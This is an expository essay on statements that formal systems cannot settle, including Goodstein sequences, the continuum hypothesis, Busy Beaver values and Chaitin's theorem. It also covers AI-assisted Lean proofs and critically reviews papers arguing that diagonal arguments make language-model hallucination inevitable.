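For more than forty years after Gödel's paper, the known statements that Peano arithmetic could not settle were mostly consistency statements and others that logicians had built for the purpose. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found one that looks like ordinary combinatorics, a strengthening of Frank Ramsey's theorem. In the original theorem, every k-element subset of {1, …, N} is given one of r colours. For any k, r and m, a large enough N guarantees a set H of at least m of these numbers whose k-element subsets all have the same colour. Paris and Harrington also required H to have at least as many members as its smallest member, so {3, 8, 20} qualifies and {4, 8, 20} does not. A large enough N still exists for every k, r and m, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this general statement.

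Goodstein's theorem is easier to try out. We write 4 in powers of 2, exponents included, as 2^2. We then replace every 2 with a 3, which gives 3^3 = 27, and subtract 1 to get 26. Next we write 26 in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and continue with 5, 6 and so on.

| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2^2 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
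| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

If we start from 3 instead, we get 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 4 also reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits.

Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. The last column of the table shows why. It replaces the base with ω, Cantor's first infinite number, which is larger than every whole number. Changing the base therefore leaves the expression in that column unchanged, and subtracting 1 always makes it smaller. Between bases 5 and 6, for example, one ω becomes 5. Infinite numbers of this kind cannot decrease forever, so the sequence must end.

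Gentzen had used the same principle about infinite numbers to prove the consistency of arithmetic. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, because the theorem implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic can prove that the sequence reaches 0 for any particular starting number, since this is a finite computation, but it cannot prove the general statement. ZFC and Lean can prove it, so neither theorem is an obstacle for today's provers.

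### The continuum hypothesis

Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, and conjectured that no set has a size in between. Hilbert put this conjecture, the continuum hypothesis, first in his list of problems for the twentieth century. Gödel showed in 1938 that ZFC cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it, both assuming that ZFC is consistent.

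One can show that axioms do not imply a statement by describing a structure in which the axioms hold and the statement fails, as the one-number arithmetic did for the small addition system. Jesse Michael Han and Floris van Doorn carried this out for the continuum hypothesis in Lean, in a proof they published in 2020:

1. They defined formulas, the axioms of ZFC and proofs from them as objects that Lean can reason about.
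2. They built a universe of sets in which a statement can have truth values between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The values form a Boolean algebra, which means that they combine by the usual laws for "and", "or" and "not".
3. They proved that every axiom of ZFC has the value 1 in this universe, and that the rules of inference preserve this value. Every theorem of ZFC therefore has the value 1.
4. They chose an algebra that gives the universe a vast supply of new real numbers. The continuum hypothesis then has the value 0, so ZFC cannot prove it.
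5. They chose another algebra that adds a way of matching the real numbers with the smallest uncountable set. The negation of the hypothesis then has the value 0, so ZFC cannot refute it.

Cohen invented this technique, called forcing. ZFC could not have proved the final result. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that ZFC fails to prove some statement is also a proof that ZFC is consistent. Lean's axioms are strong enough to prove that ZFC is consistent. Carneiro (2026) showed in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* that a small part of Lean can prove the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The proof uses two of Lean's levels of types and the principle that every statement is either true or false.

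Lean cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, because forcing also works on models of Lean's axioms. But forcing changes no facts about whole numbers, so adding the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC would not help a prover with any question about programs or equations. Similarly, BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* uses a theorem of Joseph Shoenfield to conclude that whenever ZFC proves that a Turing machine never halts, ZF, which omits the axiom of choice, proves it too.

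### The Busy Beaver function

In 1962 Tibor Radó defined a function that turns independence into a question about particular numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. No program can compute BB(n) for every n. With such a program, we could tell whether any of these n-state machines halts on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never halt.

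The fifth Busy Beaver value is 47,176,870. To prove it, volunteers analysed 181,385,789 machines, according to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), and checked the whole proof in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). One five-state machine, Skelet #1, falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 10^51 steps, so plain simulation would never have shown that it runs forever. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to translate most of the proof into Lean. The part about Skelet #1 was translated last, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026).

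A fixed theory can determine only finitely many values of BB. Let F be a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and let M be an N-state machine that searches for a contradiction in F and halts if it finds one.

1. Suppose F proves "BB(N) = L" for some number L.
2. M never halts, because F is consistent. F can verify that M is still running after L steps, since this is a finite computation.
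3. F can then conclude that M never halts, because by step 1 no N-state machine halts after more than L steps.
4. But "M never halts" means that F is consistent, and F cannot prove that.

So F cannot prove any value for BB(N). The argument also works for every larger number of states, because we can add unused states to M. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) points out that F cannot even prove an upper bound on BB(N). F can prove lower bounds by tracing the steps of machines that halt.

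The smaller we can make M, the sooner ZFC runs out. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit example in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016). It relied on a result of Harvey Friedman's for which no published proof exists. Later machines search directly for a contradiction in ZF. BusyBeaverWiki's history includes these records:

| Date | States | Found by |
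|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Yedidia and Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| August 2024 | 636 | Rohan Ridenour |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

People wrote Rocq proofs for the last three with the help of AI. If ZFC is consistent, it therefore cannot determine BB(215), and the first value it cannot determine is between BB(6) and BB(215). Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC cannot determine BB(20) and that Peano arithmetic cannot determine BB(10).

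In November 2026 GPT-6 Astra helped find a machine with only 192 states that halts if and only if the set theory New Foundations is inconsistent, as theHigherGeometer (2026) reported. This does not lower the bound for ZFC, because New Foundations is a weaker theory that ZFC can prove consistent.

BusyBeaverWiki credits Oscar Cunningham with observing that Peano arithmetic could prove ZF consistent if the true value of BB(215) were added as an axiom. Nobody knows how to find that value.

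### Chaitin's theorem

Gregory Chaitin found a different source of unprovable statements in the early 1970s. The complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million 0s has low complexity, and a string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million. Chaitin showed that for every consistent F with enough arithmetic, there is a number c such that F cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity greater than c.

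The proof uses a program that searches the F-proofs for one showing that some string has a complexity greater than c, and prints the first such string it finds. Suppose the program takes 10,000 bits, most of them for F's axioms and rules, plus the digits of c. With c = 20,000, it has about 10,015 bits. If the search succeeded, F would prove that no program of 20,000 bits or less can print the string. But F could also prove that this shorter program prints it, which is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds.

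Yet almost all long strings have a complexity above 20,000. There are fewer than 2^20,001 programs of at most 20,000 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 of the strings with 20,011 bits have a complexity of 20,000 or less. If someone tosses a coin 20,011 times and records the results as bits, there is a better than 99.9 percent chance that the string's complexity is above 20,000 and that F cannot prove it.

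Chaitin's theorem applies only to statements that a particular string has a complexity above a particular number. F can still prove "x = x" for every string x, however complex, and it can prove that most strings of a given length are complex. Chaitin's comparison to weight, in which ten pounds of axioms cannot yield a twenty-pound theorem, therefore does not hold in general. The constant c also does not measure how much F can prove. Its value depends on the programming language, as Panu Raatikainen stressed in 1998, and we can lengthen a list of axioms without being able to prove anything new. The theorem gives no reason to think that any given conjecture in number theory is independent, or that the number of parameters in a language model limits the theorems it can find.

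### Equations in whole numbers

The equation x² + y² = 4z + 3 has no integer solution. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so the left side never leaves a remainder of 3. In his tenth problem, posed in 1900, Hilbert asked for a general method to decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution.

No such method exists. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson showed in 1961 that equations can describe any computably enumerable set if unknowns may appear as exponents. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich used the Fibonacci numbers to express exponentiation through polynomial equations. Together these results translate programs into equations, as described in the first section, so a general method for equations would solve the halting problem.

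As with halting, every sound theory therefore fails to prove some true statement that an equation has no solution. We can get an example for ZFC by taking a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and translating it into an equation. Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz wrote out such an equation in 2012, for a set theory that is consistent exactly if ZFC is. If ZFC is consistent, the equation has no solution, but ZFC cannot prove this. The equation is enormous, and mathematicians would have had no other reason to study it.

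### What AI systems have proved

AI systems have meanwhile settled questions that mathematicians wanted answered. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, and had written out the full solution in Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on 20 November.

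On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found "working with Claude", according to the announcement quoted by Yates (2026) in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, lies on the line with real part 1/2. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. AI had earlier proved that these zeros are at most 3/8 away from that line, as Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The full proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper to explain it.

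A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement, and Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

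Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption. The checker nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads to check the proof, and another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that con-leche's creator wrote it because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

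Comparing the statements matters because a valid proof can prove the wrong theorem. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files accompanying OpenAI's AI-written papers did not state the theorem the paper claimed. It also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had tracked 32 AI solutions to Paul Erdős's problems, 14 of which were already in earlier papers.

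None of these successes conflicts with Gödel's theorem, which does not imply that the Riemann hypothesis is unprovable. They also do not show that independence is rare, because a successful search finds only statements that have proofs. Strictly speaking, the Lean proof does not guarantee that ZFC proves the hypothesis, because Lean is stronger than ZFC. BusyBeaverWiki makes the same reservation about the Rocq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value, but adds that the argument uses nothing beyond ZF.

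### A failed search or a missing proof?

When a prover fails to settle a conjecture, its axioms may be unable to settle it, or the prover may not have searched long enough. A long time without a solution is poor evidence that a problem is independent of the axioms. A week before Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters still expected one around 2035, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

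If ZFC is consistent, no program can list all and only the statements independent of it. With such a list, we could decide whether any statement is a theorem of ZFC by searching for a proof of it, a proof of its negation, or its entry in the list, and no program can decide this. A prover that works in Lean also cannot prove any statement independent of Lean's axioms, because it would thereby prove the axioms consistent. At best it can prove that a statement is independent if the axioms are consistent, or move to stronger axioms.

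People can still find that particular conjectures are independent of the axioms. One way is to show that the conjecture implies the consistency of the axioms, as Kirby and Paris did. There is also reason to suspect independence when a conjecture has the form "for every x there is a y" and the smallest suitable y grows extremely fast as x increases. For example, the lengths of Goodstein sequences outgrow every function that Peano arithmetic can prove to have a value for all inputs. Forcing cannot establish independence for conjectures about whole numbers.

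For many conjectures, a proof of independence would also settle whether they are true. Goldbach's conjecture claims that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, checking a single counterexample would refute it in ZFC. So if ZFC cannot refute the conjecture, it is true, and anyone who proved it independent of ZFC would have proved it from stronger assumptions. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this kind. The conjecture that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2 is not obviously equivalent to one, because no finite calculation could show that the pairs run out, and a proof of its independence would leave open whether it is true.

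Small Turing machines provide test cases. One 25-state machine halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) shows that a 15-state machine can test a conjecture of Erdős that every power of 2 beyond 2^8 has a digit 2 when written in base 3. AI solvers helped settle whether many six-state machines halt in September 2026, according to that month's issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR*.

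Nobody has determined whether Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine discovered in June 2024, ever halts, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the sixth Busy Beaver value as unsolved. Antihydra starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. At each step it multiplies the number by 3/2 and rounds down. It adds 2 to the counter if the number was even before the step and subtracts 1 if it was odd, and it halts if the counter would drop below 0. Even and odd numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so the counter should keep rising and the machine should run forever. If it does halt, a long enough simulation will show it, but if it runs forever, nobody knows whether that can be proved in ZFC.

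## Do diagonal arguments prove that language models must hallucinate?

Diagonal arguments prove that language models must hallucinate only if "hallucinate" means much less than it does in ordinary speech. For any list of language models, a diagonal argument constructs a set of "correct" answers such that every model on the list gets at least one wrong. It does not show that a model must be wrong about history, medicine or arithmetic, and a model that is allowed to answer "I don't know" need not state any falsehood. Language models do state falsehoods, but the better explanations are statistical and do not rely on Gödel's theorem or the halting problem.

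### A table of models and prompts

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that always stops and returns one string for each prompt. A "ground truth function" f assigns exactly one correct output to every prompt. Training gives the model a series of prompts with their correct outputs, and each new example can produce a new version of the model. The model hallucinates with respect to f if every version gives a wrong output for at least one of the infinitely many prompts. The wrong output need not be plausible, and "I don't know" counts as wrong unless f assigns that string to the prompt.

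The proof starts from any collection of models that some program can list. Xu and colleagues point out that all existing models belong to such a collection, because their running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the input.

1. List every version of every model in one sequence, and list all prompts in another.
2. Make a table with a row for each model version and a column for each prompt, and fill in the outputs.
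3. For each n, let f assign to the nth prompt some string other than the nth model's output.
4. The nth model then differs from f on the nth prompt, so every model on the list hallucinates with respect to f.

Here is the table for three models and three prompts, where f adds 1 to each number on the diagonal.

| | 2 + 2 | 3 × 3 | 10 − 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 9 | 6 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **9** | 7 |
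| Model 3 | 5 | 9 | **6** |
| f | 5 | 10 | 7 |

In ordinary arithmetic, Model 1 gets everything right and the other two models make one mistake each. Judged by f, Model 1 is wrong on all three prompts, and the only correct outputs are the two arithmetical mistakes. The proof is still valid, because the definition of f doesn't require the correct outputs to fit what the prompts mean.

A small change to the argument makes each model wrong on infinitely many prompts. Let f assign to the nth prompt a string that differs from the outputs of the first n models on that prompt. In the table, f could be one more than the largest of those outputs, which gives 5, 10 and 8. On an infinite list, the nth model is then wrong on the nth prompt and every later one.

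No program can list all the programs that always stop, because the diagonal function would be another such program and would be missing from the list. To cover every possible model, Xu and colleagues therefore apply the argument to one model at a time, using a list of only that model's versions. The function f then depends on the model.

### Which correct answers?

The theorem shows that for every list of models there is some f on which they all err. It doesn't show that they err on every f, so a model on the list might make no errors on the f that gives the capitals of countries or the boiling points of liquids. A program can also correctly compute the f on which they all err, by running the nth model on the nth prompt and adding 1. That program was not on the list. If we add it, there is a new f on which every model on the longer list errs. As with halting predictors, the case a program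 gets wrong depends on the program.

Xu and colleagues also prove that if a program can list a collection of functions, giving each as a program that always stops, then some language model can learn every function in the collection. The model makes no errors after finitely many examples. It can do this by always using the first function on the list that fits all the examples so far.

We can make f independent of the models, but then no program can compute it. Suzuki and others construct one assignment of correct answers on which every possible model errs infinitely often. A program that computed a correct answer for every prompt would itself be a model without errors, so no such program exists. The halting problem is a more natural example. Any program that answers every halting question with "yes" or "no" is wrong infinitely often. If it made only finitely many mistakes, we could add a table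 of corrections and get a program that solves the halting problem, which is impossible. A system that always answers must therefore err on some real questions, but they are questions about arbitrary programs.

For a single model, the diagonal question amounts to "Will you answer this question with 'no'?" A model that must reply "yes" or "no" will be wrong either way, and so would a person. Xu and colleagues infer that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, since their formal world is part of it. This is true for a system that must answer every question, but one such trick question would be enough to make it true.

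Another of their theorems is closer to practice. A model is given the complete ranking of some items, such as songs, and then has to pick which of two new songs ranks higher. For every model there is a computable ranking that makes its answer wrong each time, however many songs it has been given. The examples contain no information about the new songs, so the right answer would be "unknown", and any learner that picked one would be guessing, even with unlimited computing power.

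### The experiments

Xu and colleagues tested five models between December 2023 and May 2024, including Llama 3 and two versions of GPT-4. They asked each model to list every string of a given length made of the letters a and b, and told it not to reply with a script. A model passed if one of three attempts was correct. Llama 2 reached length 2, both versions of GPT-4 reached length 6, and no model reached length 7.

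The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so a model with polynomial running time must fail at some length. But this growth does not explain a failure at length 7, where there are only 128 strings. The complete answer has 896 characters, far fewer than the models could handle, as Xu and colleagues note with surprise.

In a second task, the models saw examples of an ordering of strings, which were binary numbers in disguise, and judged further statements about the ordering. All five models failed. The third task was to return a particular character of a random string. Under the theory, a model can learn this task without error, yet all five failed to return the fifth character of strings with 256 or more characters. These models are long out of date, and the diagonal argument does not explain their failures on such short and easily computable tasks.

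### From undecidable problems to wrong dates

In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) argue more broadly that every stage of a language model's work, from collecting the training data to checking the output, has a nonzero probability of producing hallucinations. Their premises are Gödel's first theorem and the undecidability of both the halting problem and the acceptance problem (deciding whether a given machine accepts a given input).

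Their Gödelian argument concerns a model that prints the sentence "there are true facts beyond the facts in my training data". If the sentence is false, the model has printed a falsehood. If it is true, they argue, nothing in the training data can verify it, and they count unverifiable statements as hallucinations too. The sentence is true, because any finite collection of facts omits infinitely many facts about sums. The conclusion therefore depends on counting a true statement as a hallucination, and Gödel's theorem is not needed to show that finite data are incomplete.

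They next consider whether a model can find one fact in a large body of data. They turn this into the task of deciding, for any Turing machine and any string, whether the machine accepts only that string, and they let the data grow to infinity. This task is undecidable. (Their proof overlooks machines that accept several strings, but this is easy to fix by first changing the machine so that it rejects every other string.) But a retrieval system only has to search a finite database, which it can do by reading the entries one by one. It does not have to predict the behaviour of every possible machine. One of their examples of hallucination is the statement that Neil Armstrong walked on the moon in 1959. A program can avoid this error by looking up the year in a table that contains the correct date.

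The argument about generation starts from the fact that transformers with unlimited intermediate steps can simulate any Turing machine, so no program can decide, for every model and prompt, whether the output will ever end. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that a model cannot predict its own output, that it can therefore generate anything, and that it will therefore sometimes hallucinate. Neither of the last two steps follows. A pocket calculator gives correct results without predicting them first. And although the general problem is undecidable, particular models can still be predictable, such as one that answers every prompt with "I don't know".

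A model that samples its words at random has a nonzero probability of error for a much simpler reason. If it gives every string some probability, it gives some probability to false ones, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) mention in passing in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. This source of error disappears if the software always picks the most probable token.

Banerjee and colleagues also argue that a fact-checker cannot correct every output in finitely many steps, even if it can consult a model that always gives the perfect answer. But if the output and the perfect answer are both finite strings, a program can compare them letter by letter and copy the perfect one. A difficulty arises only if one of them might never end.

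They illustrate their claims with a single prompt, which asks for a five-word sentence, preceded by an announcement that five words are left, preceded by an announcement that ten words are left, and so on for as long as possible. By their own account, a correct response would have to begin at infinity. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all failed. No finite text could satisfy the request, so the models' failure is not evidence about questions that have an answer.

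### Infinitely many errors that users almost never see

Journalists and an online encyclopedia have cited these theorems as fundamental limits of language models. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument and ask how often users would encounter the errors. They define the hallucination probability as the chance that a model gives an unacceptable output to a prompt drawn at random from those users send. Every prompt has at least one acceptable output and may have several. For example, one acceptable output for "Is the continuum hypothesis true?" is that ZFC can neither prove nor refute it.

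A model can err on infinitely many prompts and still have a tiny hallucination probability. Suppose that the nth prompt on the list arrives with probability 1/2^n, so the first makes up half of all the prompts that users send, the second a quarter, and so on. Take the 21st model in the construction with infinitely many errors. It is wrong on every prompt from the 21st onward. Suppose it answers the first 20 correctly. The total probability of an error is then

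1/2^21 + 1/2^22 + 1/2^23 + … = 1/2^20,

or about one in a million. The model is right on only 20 prompts and wrong on infinitely many, but a user would hardly ever notice.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that this is possible in general. For any distribution of prompts and any assignment of acceptable outputs, even an uncomputable one, enough training data can almost certainly make the hallucination probability as small as we like. They make these assumptions:

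- The training prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the users' prompts.
- Every output in the training data is acceptable.
- To say in advance how much data is enough, we must know something about the length of prompts, for example that at least 99.6 percent of them have no more than 20 characters. Without such knowledge, more data will still reduce the errors eventually, but nobody can fix the amount beforehand.

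The proof uses a learner that memorises the training examples and returns an empty string for every other prompt. Only finitely many prompts are short, and very long ones are rare, so with enough data the learner has seen almost everything users will ask.

If prompts consist of 26 letters and spaces and have the lengths just mentioned, the bound in the paper requires about 2 × 10^34 examples, which is impractically many, to bring the hallucination probability below 1 percent with 99 percent confidence. No learner can avoid needing such amounts unless it exploits some regularity of language. Suzuki and colleagues also show that the assumption about length is necessary. Without it, for any learner and any fixed amount of data, there are prompts and correct answers for which the hallucination probability is at least 1/4 in at least a third of training runs.

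The result therefore gives no reason to expect real models to stop hallucinating. It shows that frequent errors must come from a model's data, its training method or a lack of computing time, and not from the limit in the diagonal argument. Whether rare errors matter depends on the use. Suzuki and colleagues compare them to the small risk of losing information that engineers accept in data compression. But at a billion prompts a day, an error rate of one in a million means a thousand errors a day. That rate also applies only to prompts drawn at random, not to prompts someone has chosen to make the model fail.

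### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains the errors statistically. Developers first train a base model to imitate the distribution of a large body of text, then train it further to be useful and accurate. The paper shows that the first stage leads to errors even when the text contains no falsehoods.

They begin with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear there exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of items that occur exactly once in a random sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. So if many facts appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all. Turing devised this estimate, but it is unrelated to his work on computability. A faster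 computer would not help, because the missing birthdays are not in the data. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this bound, which did not include prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

The general argument compares generating statements with judging them. We can use any language model as a judge by letting it call a statement valid if the model gives that statement more than a certain probability. Suppose we test this judge on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors, and it is wrong in a fraction e of cases. The model's own rate of errors is then at least

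2e − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ.

The second term is small for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The third term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities depart from actual frequencies, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the judge can do no better than chance, e is 1/2, and the model will be wrong nearly every time.

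A model that makes no errors must therefore be badly calibrated, but such a model can exist. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample to the general claim is a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem of Xu and colleagues covers this program, because it is computable and always stops. By their definition, the program hallucinates whenever it says "I don't know" to a question for which f gives a different answer, even though it never says anything false. The two papers reach different conclusions about whether hallucination is inevitable largely because Xu and colleagues count these responses as hallucinations and Kalai and colleagues don't.

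Later training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage this. They award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing can only raise the score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model is 80 percent sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it does better to abstain. At 95 percent, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

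### When a system must be able to say "I don't know"

Xu and colleagues also write that a model may decline any number of questions, but will hallucinate in some formal world as soon as it answers one outside its training data. This means little, because it is also true of the calculator, which can correctly add 3 and 8 without having seen that sum before. The calculator hallucinates in any formal world whose f counts 11 as the wrong answer.

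Provers that rely on Lean's kernel also abstain when they have no proof, so they certify no falsehoods if Lean's axioms are sound.

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) identify easy-looking problems for which a reliable system has to abstain. In one, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ units per second, and the task is to find how long each treatment should last to make the total time as short as possible. The answer is to use only the faster treatment. With a₁ = 1/10 and a₂ = 1/2, the patient gets the second treatment for two seconds. If the rates are equal, any division of the time is equally good.

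A question may give a rate as a numeral or as a program that calculates it to any desired accuracy, so the same problem can be worded in many ways. The paper's example is a collection of problems in which only one has equal rates. If each problem has one fixed wording, some program always answers correctly. It stores the answer to the question with equal rates, and for every other question it calculates both rates more and more accurately until one is clearly larger.

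No system that always answers can handle every wording. We can construct a question that defeats it:

1. Give each rate as a program that simulates the system on this very question and outputs 1/2 for as long as the simulated system has not answered.
2. When the system answers, the programs check which treatment it has given less time, and raise that treatment's rate by an amount too small to contradict the digits they have already produced.
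3. That treatment is now the faster one, and the correct answer was to use nothing else. The system's answer is wrong.

This is again a diagonal argument, but Bastounis and colleagues distinguish their result from ordinary undecidability, because some program solves every problem in the collection if the wording is fixed. They calculate that a question at most 3,300 characters longer than the system's own program is enough to defeat the system, if the rates are given in the programming language MATLAB. A language model's program includes its parameters, so the question would be enormous. They also show ChatGPT and Gemini failing on short versions of the problem, but those failures must have had more ordinary causes.

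A system that is never wrong can still accept every wording if it has a time limit. It calculates the two rates, and if it finds that they differ before time runs out, it gives the answer with a proof. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know". If the rates differ, a long enough limit always leads to an answer, but if they are equal, the system always abstains, even though any answer would have been correct. No program can determine in advance which wordings will never get an answer, so the system has to stop at a time limit. More generally, the questions that an error-free system would answer if given enough time form a computably enumerable set, like the sentences that a system would certify.

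### Can another program detect the errors?

Bastounis and colleagues show that if a system always answers the dosage problems instead of sometimes abstaining, no separate checker can tell for every question whether the answer was right. Even a checker that makes random choices cannot do so with a probability above 1/2 on every question.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) relates hallucination detection to language identification, a game Mark Gold introduced in 1967. A teacher chooses one set of strings from a known collection of sets and lists its members one by one. A learner keeps guessing which set it is, and wins if it eventually settles on the right one. In detection, the set contains the correct statements, and the detector must eventually decide whether a given model produces only members of that set. The paper proves that detection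 from correct examples alone is as hard as language identification, which is impossible for many collections.

A simple example shows why. Suppose the correct statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some limit, and the model outputs every whole number. If there is a limit, the model hallucinates. The teacher lists 0 to 10 over and over until the detector reports a hallucination, which it must eventually do because the limit might be 10. The teacher then adds 11 and waits for the next report, adds 12, and so on. If this continues forever, the teacher lists every whole number, so the model never hallucinates, but the detector reports a hallucination infinitely often.

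Examples of false statements, labelled as false, remove the obstacle. In the small case, the detector can assume there are no hallucinations until it sees a number labelled false. The paper proves that with such examples, for every collection it considers, a detector can always be right from some point on, although it may not be able to tell when it has reached that point.

### A different kind of impossibility

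Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, reaches a similar-sounding conclusion without a diagonal argument. Karpowicz treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and each trying to influence the answer. Ideally, the parts would report truthfully, every relevant part would contribute, the answer would be the best their knowledge allows, and the model would be no more confident than the parts justify. Karpowicz uses a theorem by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont about auctions and similar mechanisms to show that no way of combining the reports can meet all four conditions when the parts compete over a fact they all hold. Two related theorems in the paper use other ways of accounting for confidence.

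Karpowicz uses "hallucination" to mean excess confidence, and states that the theorem does not prove the output false. A lucky guess, for example, can be both overconfident and correct. Karpowicz also compares the result with Gödel's theorem, but calls the comparison speculation and does not use it as a premise or a conclusion.

In the paper's opening example, a user asks how trade talks between two countries ended, and the model has no information except that the talks took place. It can answer that they took place and that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz counts this answer as a compromise too, because users may prefer an invented agreement, but everything in the answer is true.

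## Do the limits lapse because real computers are finite?

Some of the limits do lapse. The halting theorem is about programs whose memory can grow without limit, which no real computer has. If a machine has a fixed amount of memory and no outside input, we can always decide whether it will halt. But the decision can take far more time than anyone has, and finite versions of Turing's and Gödel's arguments put lower bounds on the resources such problems require. No finite computer can answer every question about programs without a memory limit, either.

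### Every finite machine halts or repeats

A computer with n bits of memory, counting everything in it that can change, has at most 2^n configurations. If it receives no input and makes no random choices, each configuration determines the next. So within 2^n steps it either halts or returns to an earlier configuration, in which case it loops forever.

To find out whether a machine with n bits of memory halts or loops, we can run two copies of it side by side, one twice as fast as the other. If the machine halts, the fast copy halts first. If it loops, the fast copy eventually reaches the same configuration as the slow one. This method is always right and needs little more than 2n bits of memory. Rice's theorem also fails for such machines, because only finitely many inputs fit into the memory and a program can test the machine on all of them.

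Terribile (1989), in *The Halting Problem*, discussed the objection that real computers are finite for a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, which was already small at the time. That is 524,288 bits, so the computer has about 10^157,826 configurations. Even 300 bits, which is less than 40 bytes, have about 2 × 10^90 configurations. A computer that went through a billion billion configurations per second would need about 6 × 10^64 years to visit all of those 2 × 10^90 configurations.

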